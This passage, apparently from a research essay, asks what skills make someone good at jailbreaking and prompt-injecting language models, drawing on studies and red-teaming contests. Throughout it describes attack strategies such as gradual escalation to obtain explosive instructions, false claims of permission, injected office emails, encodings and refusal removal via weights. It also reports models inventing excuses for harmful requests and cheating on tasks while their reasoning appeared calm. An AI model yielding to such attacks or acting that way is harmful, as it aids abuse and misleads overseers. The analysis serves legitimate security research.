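The pretext carries over most directly. Besides splitting up their tasks, the criminals in the Talos logs claimed ownership to get past guardrails. A model usually can't check such a claim, and sometimes the user doesn't even need to make one. In the paper that Schneier quotes, when reasoning models were asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, they supplied an innocent explanation themselves, such as a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had mentioned nothing of the kind. The paper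 calls this self-jailbreaking. Adding a little safety reasoning to the training data was enough to keep the models safe, so this weakness seems fixable.

Choosing a role carries over too, but an attacker can give the model a role as well as taking one himself. A con artist might pose as a bank manager or an auditor. If he instead asked a bank clerk to pretend to have no rules, the clerk might play along but would be unlikely to hand over real money, whereas a model's answer in its new role may contain real information.

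One attack that used gradual escalation followed the course of a slow con. *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), published on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes a test in which the security company Mindgard talked to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 25 rounds. The tester first made the model doubt its own account of what it could say, then flattered it, and eventually got detailed instructions for making an explosive. This is a single success by a company that sells AI security, and it doesn't show whether 25 rounds of a different conversation would have worked as well.

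An attacker can steer such a conversation step by step because the transcript persists and the model rereads it each time it replies. The model probably doesn't build up a mood. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns were mostly local, meaning that they reflected whatever mattered to the text at hand and did not track a lasting emotional state. An attacker therefore can't wear a model down over several days and expect the effect to carry over into a new conversation.

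Building rapport over weeks has little counterpart in attacks on language models. In "pig-butchering" frauds, online scammers build a victim's trust over a long series of exchanges before they take the money. Most of that effort would be wasted on a model that starts each conversation afresh. A product with stored memories might let an attacker build on earlier conversations, but the attacker would be planting text in a record rather than earning trust.

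An attacker also has no face to read, and the model's prose is a poor substitute. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a model's internal representation of "desperate" during impossible programming tasks, it cheated more, yet its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical. However, the Mindgard tester could see the model's reasoning, which showed its confusion about whether a hidden filter was blocking its words. Con artists rarely have that kind of access to a target. NVIDIA describes a habit of easing off when a refusal seems near, which may depend on signals like these that an attacker learns by spending time with models.

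Even less of the craft transfers to indirect injection. The attacker writes one message, and the model reads it later in someone else's session. The attacker can't build up requests over a conversation or recover from a mistake, so nearly everything depends on the pretext and on rehearsal.

### What OpenAI takes from the comparison

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the reasoning. Early injections could be blunt commands planted on a web page. As models got better at ignoring those, attackers added elements of social engineering, and OpenAI considers the resulting attacks the most effective it now sees. It gives no counts but describes a 2025 attack that outside researchers reported. An email written as a follow-up to a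 meeting listed plausible office chores and stated that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

OpenAI argues that a filter will usually miss an email like this, because detecting it amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends that defenders give an AI system the controls a human employee would have in the same position. For example, a firm that lets customer service staff issue refunds expects customers to deceive them occasionally, so its software caps the amount. Similarly, ChatGPT has a check that looks for information from a conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either shows it to the user for approval or blocks it.

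David C gave much the same advice by treating the model as a confusable deputy. Limiting the damage makes sense whether the model is gullible or simply unable to tell who is giving the orders, so we can't tell from the success of such limits which description is correct. OpenAI itself pairs the social-engineering comparison with a conventional security technique, tracing how text an attacker can influence could lead to harmful actions.

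The comparison with scams can also shape expectations. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams, will probably never be fully solved. The Decoder called the comparison misleading. The two differ in at least one important way. A phisher who wants an employee to obey an email has to impersonate someone with authority. An injection may not need to impersonate anyone because, as Ye and colleagues found, how a passage sounds can outweigh the label marking its source. If a stranger's undisguised instruction works for that reason, the model hasn't been conned in any ordinary sense.

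### Compliance without persuasion

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Serbanescu and Dehghantanha, 2025) defines persuasion as changing beliefs, values or attitudes. By that definition, getting a forbidden answer with a persuasive prompt doesn't prove that the model was persuaded. Its assessment of the request, or something like it, would also have to change.

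Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such a change inside several open models. They recorded internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, just before the reply. At the end of the request, activity grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. Just before the reply, it grouped by whether the model would refuse.

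To check that the "harmful" and "refusal" directions were different, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's internal activity in the "harmful" direction changed its answer to yes, while pushing it in the "refusal" direction generally left the answer at no.

Some jailbreaks, which seem to include persuasive prompts, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector that read the harmfulness signal in one model, Qwen2, caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past a model's training, while a separate filter caught 17.8%. So in many of these cases, the model still represented the request as harmful even though it answered.

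By contrast, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found signs that jailbreaks suppress the representation of harmfulness itself. Part of the disagreement may come from which positions researchers examine. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) notes that most analyses of this type use the last position before the reply, which is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. Self-jailbreaking looks more like real persuasion because the models appeared to treat a request as less harmful after inventing an excuse for it, although they were persuading themselves.

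A defender of the persuasion view can reply that people also comply without being convinced. Schneier and Raghavan mention workers who obey a superior's order while believing that it breaks the rules. Similarly, a social engineer only needs the receptionist to open the door, even if the receptionist still thinks it's wrong. This reply is fairly good as far as it goes, because a model that still recognizes harm could be complying under pressure as people do.

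Persuasion does less to explain why models also yield to text that would put no pressure on a person. The suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* are computer-generated strings, often resembling gibberish, that an attacker adds to a forbidden request. They work by capturing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens most influence the next one. Suppressing that capture weakened the attacks with little harm to the model's usefulness. Huxiu also describes researchers in Rome who rewrote 1,200 dangerous requests as poetry and got far more of them answered, though a poem gives no reason to comply.

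A persuasive prompt appeals to authority or sympathy, but it also differs from a blunt one in length, vocabulary and style. Any of these differences could explain why it gets past training that concentrated on blunt requests. To show that the appeal is responsible, an experimenter has to compare the prompt with one of similar length and style that leaves the appeal out.

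## The case that it is reverse engineering of an unfamiliar machine

On a third view, most of the skill in attacking language models is running experiments that compare two prompts differing in only one respect. Attackers don't know at first what a particular system's filters and training respond to. They might try a sympathetic story or a cipher, and they succeed by patiently working out which one that system lets through. If this view is right, reverse engineers should do well, because their job already involves inferring hidden rules from visible behaviour.

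### One change at a time

Suppose a shop's chatbot refuses to compare a vacuum cleaner with a rival brand's. A tester might guess that a filter is blocking the rival's name, and can test this by replacing the name with a description of the product and changing nothing else. If the chatbot now answers, the guess remains plausible. If it still refuses, the system prompt may forbid all comparisons, which the tester can check by asking for a comparison of two of the shop's own vacuum cleaners. A refusal that uses the same stock sentence every time probably comes from a filter, while one that mentions vacuum cleaners and varies in wording probably comes from the model.

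The tester forms a hypothesis, makes a minimal change to the input, observes the result and revises the hypothesis. The reverse engineers whom Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched did much the same once they had a specific guess to test.

Some attackers also build a test bench. One participant in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* wrote a system prompt that told a model never to give its final answer, then attacked the model. The participant knew both the instruction and the answer, and so could tell whether an attack had really overridden the instruction. Others called this "white boxing".

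### Fuzzing and protocol analysis

Security researchers have long automated a cruder version of this loop through fuzzing, which dates from 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for failures. It starts from valid inputs, called seeds, and mutates them into variants. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the program's code each input reaches and prioritize seeds that reach new parts. A check called an "oracle" then determines whether a run has revealed a bug.

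*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and Xing, 2023) applied fuzzing to jailbreak prompts, with no access to the target's code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) instead mutates the system message and speaker markers in the chat template. But code coverage can't guide a fuzzer here, because a language model does much the same arithmetic for every input. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) notes that fuzzing language models requires new ways to generate inputs, monitor behaviour and choose seeds.

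*Don't Listen To Me* shows that simple mutation of prompts could work well against an old model. One model repeatedly rephrased 766 prompts that had failed in the paper's human study, while another scored the replies. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts had got GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. Most of that trial and error evidently didn't need a human expert, which weakens the case for hiring reverse engineers for their patience.

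Protocol analysis is a closer match because it aims to understand how a system works, not just to find failures. An engineer without documentation can study how a thermostat exchanges data with its server by recording a message, changing one byte, sending it again and comparing the replies. After enough of these tests, the engineer knows which bytes carry the temperature and which the server uses to detect errors.

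### Where the comparison fails

The thermostat's server will usually give the same reply to the same message. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and all of them failed in the main benchmark. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a common default setting for randomness, and a judge model classified at least one response as a success for half of the requests.

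Changing one thing at a time can therefore mislead an attacker. If the model answers a reworded version of a request it had refused, the new wording may be the reason, or the old wording might have worked on a second try. When each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a wording that works 5% of the time from one that works 10% of the time takes over 400 runs of each.

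The oracle is also less reliable. A crash is hard to mistake for anything else, but someone has to decide whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when the judge model scored the replies. They read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

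A finding about a language model is therefore a success rate under stated conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers often compare rates that measure different things, and likens this to comparing one treatment's three-year survival with another's two-year survival. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that nests it in a story when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses and the story attack got one. When both could collect at most five, the rewriting attack's rate was 50 points lower. The researchers also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. Comparisons between people have the same problem, since an attacker with more attempts or a more lenient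 judge will look more skilled.

A language model also has no code to read that explains a refusal. A reverse engineer looking for a program's licence check expects to find a few lines that perform it, whereas a model's refusal comes out of billions of learned numbers. The refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues found is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but it is a statistical pattern, and finding it took access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access may have a theory that predicts refusals well but is wrong about their cause.

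*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges wanted evidence that the model systematically failed to match its documentation, and they sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that a report gave a single example of a known kind of failure.

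One participant, a security engineer whom the researchers consider typical of the conference, submitted individual prompts that each produced harmful output, and was frustrated when the judges wouldn't accept them as sufficient evidence. After several discussions he learned to demonstrate general failures of the model's filter, and he left with $2,350 of the $7,400 the organisers paid out. His security training may well have helped him find these failures, but he had to learn at the event what the judges would accept.

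NVIDIA, by contrast, holds that one failure is enough to show that failure is possible, and that repeatability isn't interesting when looking for new weaknesses. That makes sense for exploration, but the DEF CON judges were deciding whether to change a model's documentation, so they needed to know how general a failure was.

The contest also had the kind of hidden mechanism that reverse engineers look for. While processing the reports, the organisers discovered that their filter responded to harmful answers by prompting OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than substituting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting, yet many of their reports reflected it.

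### What 28 attackers said about their methods

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (PLOS ONE, January 2025) is the fullest account of how people attack models by hand. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asking each for further names. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video and invited the interviewees to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

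The interviewees' job titles included penetration tester, machine learning engineer, software developer, research scientist, assistant professor, game designer, artist and student, and one person did inventory at a cannabis farm. To protect anonymity, the researchers don't say how many people held each title, so the number with a security background is unknown. But they thank Willison and Riley Goodside by name as participants, so the study isn't independent of the people who first described prompt injection. NVIDIA's account of red teaming draws on the same interviews.

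The researchers concluded that attacking models was limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual and a team effort, and that it required an "alchemist mindset". Attackers with this mindset largely give up on explaining the model and mix things together to see what happens. One interviewee rejected the word "toolbox" because a tool has a known use, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents.

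The researchers describe people forming and testing guesses as they worked, which is somewhat like reverse engineering, and one participant spoke of a "trance state of trial and error". The resemblance is weaker in how they kept records. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should, and without one it is hard to know what changed between two attempts. A few were more methodical. One suggested a grid with 10 or 20 approaches along one side and sensitive attributes such as race and age along the other, to see where a model failed most.

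The study sorts what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques:

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Techniques | Nearest classical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and encoding | Puts the request or answer into code, a cipher or odd tokens | 7 | Web exploitation |
| Prompt injection | Adds text that poses as an overriding instruction | 3 | Web exploitation |
| Stylising | Keeps the request but changes its tone, wording or layout, or adds examples | 5 | Reverse engineering |
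| Scattershot | Asks again, starts afresh or changes the randomness setting | 3 | Reverse engineering |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Distracts the model, escalates gradually or professes good motives | 3 | Social engineering |
| Socratic questioning | Asks innocent-sounding questions to draw out bias | 2 | Social engineering |
| Roleplaying | Claims a role or gives the model one | 3 | Social engineering |
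| Emulation | Has the model imitate a computer | 1 | None |
| World building | Describes a situation in which the request is acceptable | 2 | None |
| Switching genres | Asks for a poem, a game or a forum post | 3 | None |
| Re-storying | Turns an existing story towards a new goal | 1 | None |
| Meta-prompting | Asks the model for help in getting past its limits | 2 | None |

The last column is an interpretation and doesn't come from the study. Web testers often encode input to get it past a filter, and social engineers use innocent-sounding questions to extract information. Stylising and scattershot resemble fuzzing because the attacker varies or repeats an input to see what changes. Some rows could be classified differently. For example, world building can serve as a pretext when the invented situation is an emergency.

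Four of the five strategies with no classical counterpart depend on inventing fictions or imitating kinds of writing. Meta-prompting requires the target to discuss itself, which compiled programs can't do. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025), a position paper, urges literary scholars to study language models, partly because language is the models' largest attack surface. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most corporate red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistics, history or law. If the table is roughly right, a team of only hackers may miss some attacks.

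A supporter of the reverse-engineering view could object that the table sorts the attackers' moves, whereas the view is about how they discover which moves work. For example, someone might find by careful experiment that a particular model is vulnerable to prompts written as poetry. This is a good objection, and the study can't settle it because it didn't measure how often any technique or participant succeeded.

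### What has changed since the interviews

The interviews took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the researchers note that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. One interviewee already thought that the classic form of prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, and predicted that attacks exploiting ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast direct orders to ignore instructions. OpenAI later described injections that read like ordinary office email, which fits this prediction.

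Inie similarly told PsyPost that the exact wording of an attack is unlikely to carry over from one model to another, but that the strategies behind it usually do (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*).

Defences have also gained layers. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) describes how Anthropic responded to the possible dangers of Claude Opus 4 by retraining the model to avoid harmful topics, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting access to its most capable versions. But Wilson's *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* (2026) reports that jailbreakers got past at least some of the restrictions on Anthropic's heavily guarded Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about a week of release.

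Added layers of safeguards probably make the reverse-engineering view more plausible. In 2022 an attacker could often assume that a refusal came from the model itself. Today it may come from the model or from a filter on its input or output, and a change that gets past one may not get past another. Safeguards also differ between developers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* discusses a head-to-head test by the research group FAR.AI, with mixed results across the major models. An attacker may therefore need to check whether what they learned about one product holds for the next.

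### Working with the weights

So far the attacker has seen only inputs and outputs, but some developers publish their models' weights. An attacker who downloads them can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden answer, and so have a computer search for attack strings. The attacker can also train the model to stop refusing. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish describes a project that aimed to remove a model's refusals while preserving its ability to follow instructions.

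Even when reverse engineers have the model file, a disassembler, the tool that turns compiled code back into readable instructions, is of little use to them. The weights are tables of numbers, and the software that runs them is often public. The useful knowledge is linear algebra, optimisation and experience of training models, so a machine-learning engineer would probably start well ahead of a reverse engineer.

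Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee better attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that uses the weights to compute a suffix with one that rephrases requests persuasively. Averaged over three small models, the success rate according to a judge model was 27% for the computed suffixes and 53% for the persuasive prompts. A different classifier reversed the order, with 21% for the suffixes and 7% for persuasion. The persuasive method also got five tries per request, while the suffix method got one.

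Open weights are useful even to someone attacking a closed model, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. This is probably because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways, and so share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from three families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. They measured how similar two models were by checking, on 10,000 ordinary prompts, how far the models agreed about which prompts were most alike. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

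To make two models more alike, the researchers then trained one to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. Attacks developed on the imitator worked better on the original after this training. An attacker could in principle do the same with a closed model, using only harmless queries. This resembles a reverse engineer building a replica of a locked device to take apart, except that the replica only needs to have the same weaknesses.

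These were all open models, and a closed product may have filters that an open model lacks. Angell and colleagues also describe transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. Still, people have found jailbreaks on small open-weight models that transferred straight to frontier systems. Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, discusses them in CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*.

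### Or a new craft

This evidence could instead mean that attacking models is a separate skill, which people learn by practising on models and which draws little on any older trade. Inie, who interviewed many of the best early attackers, told Dolan that traditional cybersecurity experts had "very little advantage" when language models arrived. This is an informed impression, but the study had no comparison group that could confirm it.

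One story from the interviews supports Inie. A professional red teamer described a team that first attacked language models with a methodical framework from academic research. For later systems, the team started over and did what people on Twitter had been doing for months, building new tools by trial and error. Experienced professionals were learning from hobbyists because the hobbyists had spent more time with the models.

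Reasoning about an attack is also a poor substitute for trying it. After the experiment in *Don't Listen To Me*, participants suggested two attacks that nobody had tried: offering the model a choice between two harmful requests, one much worse than the other, and moving gradually from a harmless request to a harmful one. Both seemed sensible but failed in the researchers' limited tests. Gradual escalation later worked for Mindgard against a much newer model, so someone who only reasoned about it, without testing it on each model, could easily have been wrong both times.

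Some attackers seem to succeed without experiments or craft. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports that Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the criminals' prompt logs, and that in most of their jailbreaks they simply claimed to have permission. That claim is believable for hacking tasks, because security staff legitimately perform them every day. It would probably be less useful to someone asking a well-guarded chatbot about nerve agents, where patience and practice should matter more.

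The new-craft reading and the reverse-engineering view are hard to separate, because either would lead us to expect that good attackers have spent many hours experimenting on models. If the craft is new, a reverse engineer and a novelist who start attacking models on the same day should improve at about the same rate, whereas the reverse engineer should improve faster if it is reverse engineering, at least against a system with several layers to tell apart. The interviews can't show which happens, because they began with people already known for attacking models.

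## Who wins the competitions

Contests avoid one weakness of those interviews, because anyone can sign up and everyone attacks the same target under the same rules. Organisers have collected more than three million attack attempts this way but publish much less about the attackers. Most information about the winners comes from the employers and universities in author lists and from a few paragraphs winners wrote about themselves.

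### What winners report about themselves

HackAPrompt, held in May and June 2023, is now dated because its targets were GPT-3, an early ChatGPT and Flan, a small open model. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten levels. On each level, the model had a small task, such as translating a sentence, and the entrant had to make it output an exact phrase or a hidden key instead. Nobody solved the tenth level, but entrants solved the other nine within a few days. They then competed largely on brevity, because shorter prompts earned more points.

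Four winners co-wrote the paper, and they are affiliated with universities in Sofia, Milan, New York and Arizona. One is Tagliabue, the jailbreaker with a background in psychology. The paper doesn't describe the other three's training, but it includes reports from the top three teams on how they worked.

The first-place team worked mostly by hand. It spent days on trial and error and kept track of its failures and near misses, while most of the attackers in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* did not keep track of theirs. Its first answer to the ninth level took roughly 4,000 tokens. A different approach brought that down to about 950, hand editing to about 500, and a Python program to 227. The team credited its members' varied backgrounds but didn't say what they were.

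The second-place team worked more like software engineers. They found the official test page slow, so they built their own, and for Flan they copied how the official page communicated with the model. They tried 22,000 prompts on Flan, some generated by brute force. They also noticed that the organisers had forgotten to limit the length of ChatGPT's replies, and they based one of their answers on the omission.

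The third-place team often closed the quotation marks or brackets around its input, added instructions, and then opened a new pair. SQL injection uses much the same technique. But none of the three reports lists anyone's profession, so we can't tell whether these people brought their habits from web security or developed them during the contest.

Schulhoff and colleagues found the word "please" significantly less often in successful prompts, so there was little sign that politeness helped. This is weak evidence against social engineering, though, because getting a model to print a fixed phrase leaves little room for a cover story.

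A sequel followed in 2025. *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (Learn Prompting, 2025) describes separate tracks for beginner, intermediate and advanced entrants, with $100,000 in prizes, but *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* (Schulhoff) gives the prize money as $500,000. Neither announcement covers the results. Separate tracks would also make the winners harder to compare, because someone who wins the beginners' track hasn't necessarily beaten any experts.

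Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, whose main round ran from December 2024 to February 2025, offers more detail about its leaders. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated office assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user hadn't asked for. They knew which defences each level used but couldn't see the assistant's replies. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) count 208,095 distinct prompts over two rounds. About 29,000 made the assistant act, but only about 3,000 of those also got past the defences.

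Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* quotes the top four entries in the main round. 0xSombra, who competed alone, won the grand prize and solved 36 levels by building up prompts in small, tested steps. Microsoft doesn't give this person's background. A five-person team from the security company Trend Micro also solved 36 levels and came second. The team said its earlier work on detecting prompt injection gave it a significant early advantage. It later moved up the rankings by tailoring attacks to how each of the two target models distributed its attention.

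Tran Huu Bach came third with 35 levels and described approaching the contest like a puzzle. Bach thought it suited beginners because it didn't require much prior knowledge or reading. Tsun-Han Chiang of Trend Micro, whose job involved training language models, came fourth, also with 35 levels. One level separated first place from fourth, so the order doesn't mean much.

Trend Micro's results don't clearly show that classical security skills transfer. The team had built detectors for the attack it was now attempting, and Chiang trained models, so both had gained experience with language models while working for a security company. Abdelnabi and colleagues' paper lists as authors sixteen people who submitted prize-winning attacks in either round. Ten of them worked for Trend Micro or SK Shieldus, another security company, but that likewise doesn't show which skills they had.

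In Anthropic's public challenge of 3 to 10 February 2025, the target was instead a chatbot protected by trained filters. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic was mainly interested in universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across most forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that four entries succeeded on all eight questions, on the sixth and seventh days.

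Only one of the four, from the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, counted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline, partly because it required feeding in parts of the answer to the last question. Tagliabue, who was the first to finish, and Andres Aldana passed with methods that didn't meet the definition. Anthropic names all five people but doesn't describe their backgrounds.

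The number of entrants is uncertain. Anthropic counts 339 participants, but its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out anyone who tried that level and failed. We would need to know about those people to work out who tends to succeed.

The winner of the grand prize for best single submission at the 2024 DEF CON contest had largely stopped trying to break the model. In a post for CSET, the winner describes starting with an ordinary jailbreak that switched between languages, which earned a first bounty. After talking to an organiser, the winner turned to the model card, which describes what a model can and can't do. The card didn't mention legal advice. When the winner asked for summaries of laws that didn't exist, the model made up their contents. The winning report contained 20 prompts like this, and the organisers added a warning to the card.

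The winner credits the win to understanding what the judges meant by a flaw, knowing broadly what language models can do, and having a sense of which failures hurt people. None of these is a classical hacking skill. However, the security engineer McGregor and colleagues describe earned nearly a third of the money paid out at the same event. A security professional would be at or near the top if people were ranked by money instead of by their best report.

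The table adds the contest that Melo won:

| Contest | Entrants | What earned a high place | Known about the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt 1.0, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Short prompts that worked | Universities of four winners; one has a background in psychology | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | Evidence of a general failure | Best report came from an author at CSET | McGregor and colleagues; CSET |
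| LLMail-Inject, main round, 2024–25 | 621 | Solving many levels, early | Two of the top four entries came from Trend Micro | Microsoft |
| Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 339, probably without early failures | Detailed answers to eight questions | Names only, apart from Tagliabue | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Pangea, March 2025 | Over 1,000 | Short prompts that worked | Melo, a penetration tester | Shikarpur |

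These contests rewarded different things, so "winner" means something different in each row. Some strong entries also exploited the contest as much as the model, as HackAPrompt's second-place team did with the missing limit. In a private bounty that Anthropic ran before its public challenge, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Other high-scoring reports used innocent-sounding paraphrases or very long answers that happened to match the grader's keywords. *Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that attackers target the weakest component, which here seemed to be the grading.

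Security testers routinely look for a system's weakest component. This habit may give them an edge in contests, where they can target the grader instead of the language model. Fooling a grader doesn't help a criminal who wants a working recipe.

### Who enters

Interpreting a list of winners requires knowing who entered, and Anthropic's private bounty provides some of the best information on this. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. It used its model Claude 3 Opus to score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and chose those with the highest scores. Most of the people invited had some experience of jailbreaking. The group included professors and other academic researchers, contractors who already red teamed language models, and motivated newcomers.

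About 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked at least three. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. By the stricter of two standards, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports combined.

The paper charts the participants' experience and their results separately, without connecting the two. A connection would be hard to interpret because Anthropic had already selected participants for skill. Experience could help in general and still predict little within such a group.

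Some exercises recruit more broadly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US event in late 2024 that was open to the general public and enrolled 457 people. The event's organisers wanted a large, multidisciplinary group to test three language models.

Gray Swan, which runs contests with AI companies and government institutes, has a much larger pool. McDermott writes in *Proving Ground*, a post inviting people to the company's weekly challenges, that some of its best red teamers "started with zero formal background". McDermott adds that writers, lawyers, students and other curious people can find a foothold there, but doesn't say that any of them are among the best. The post also doesn't say how many of the best red teamers had no formal background, or what they did before.

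Gray Swan also has an interest in presenting its pool as open and varied, because it needs entrants and sells their work. Its *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 people who "think differently than any internal team". In October 2026 the company announced a $300,000 challenge to find new red teamers, and its *Latest News* presents the challenge as part of making the work accessible to people of all backgrounds.

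Other descriptions of the pool are quite different. After its first contest, in autumn 2024, Gray Swan described the 631 participants as "hackers and bug bounty hunters". Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers* calls the site's users security professionals. A crowd of thousands surely includes both lawyers and bug bounty hunters, but none of these descriptions gives the proportions we would need.

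### Seven winners out of thirteen

The number of winners from each group can mislead without the number of entrants from each group. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, 700 of them security professionals. If 1% of the professionals and 2% of the other 300 succeed, seven winners are professionals and six are not. Most of the winners are security professionals, even though the other entrants were twice as likely to win.

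The mistake is to compare the winners with one another and not with the people who entered. Let *e* be the professionals' share of the entrants and *w* their share of the winners. The professionals' success rate divided by everyone else's is then

[*w* / (1 − *w*)] ÷ [*e* / (1 − *e*)]

In the example, *w* is 7/13 and *e* is 7/10. The first bracket is 7/6 and the second is 7/3, so the professionals succeed at half the rate of the others. For the contests in the table, we have at best a rough estimate of *w* and no figure for *e*.

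Two of the top four entries in LLMail-Inject came from a security company. If half of all entries came from security companies, we would expect this result even if they had no advantage. If only a tenth did, their entries reached the top four at nine times the rate of everyone else's. Both shares seem possible, so we can't tell from the ranking whether working in security helped.

Even if we knew *e*, there are too few winners to settle the matter. If entrants in both groups of the invented contest had the same chance of winning, the 300 others would still take six or more of the 13 places about one time in six. Chance matters even more with only four winners, as in Anthropic's public challenge. If 70% of the entrants were professionals with no advantage, all four winners would be professionals about a quarter of the time.

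Comparing all entrants' success rates would be much more informative than comparing winners. Contest organisers usually have records of attempts and models, so they would only need to ask entrants about their backgrounds.

### Hours, money and practice

Suppose an organiser did this and the professionals came out ahead. Their security skills would be one explanation, but there would be several others.

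People choose whether to enter these competitions, so entrants may not be typical of their professions. DEF CON is a hackers' convention, Anthropic's bounty ran through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and LLMail-Inject was an official competition at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. A web tester may enter any of these because colleagues are doing it. A lawyer who enters is probably unusually keen on language models, and may do much better than most lawyers would. Comparing the two would then understate the value of a security background. The comparison would overstate that value if the only security people who entered were those who already jailbroke models in their spare time.

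Time spent is another explanation. Anthropic estimates that its public challenge took about 3,700 hours, or roughly 11 hours for each of the 339 participants. The private bounty took an estimated 4,720 hours, about 26 for each active participant, with a wide margin of error. Individual hours probably varied widely. HackAPrompt's second-place team was exhausted after two weeks, and Melo concentrated on the Pangea contest for a month.

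Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. They report that contributions were very uneven and a few skilled participants probably had a disproportionate effect on the results.

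When a contest ranks people by their number of successes, a persistent contestant can outrank a more skilled one. Someone who succeeds in 1% of 2,000 attempts has 20 successes, while someone who succeeds in 3% of 500 has 15. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest, with almost 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attempts, that awarded part of its $171,800 in prizes for the quantity and speed of successful attacks.

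Prizes affect who tries and how hard. GPT-3 was the default target in HackAPrompt's practice area, but entrants sent it only 55,854 prompts, compared with 276,506 for ChatGPT and 227,801 for Flan. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate cash prize for Flan, though some entrants also found Flan easier to fool.

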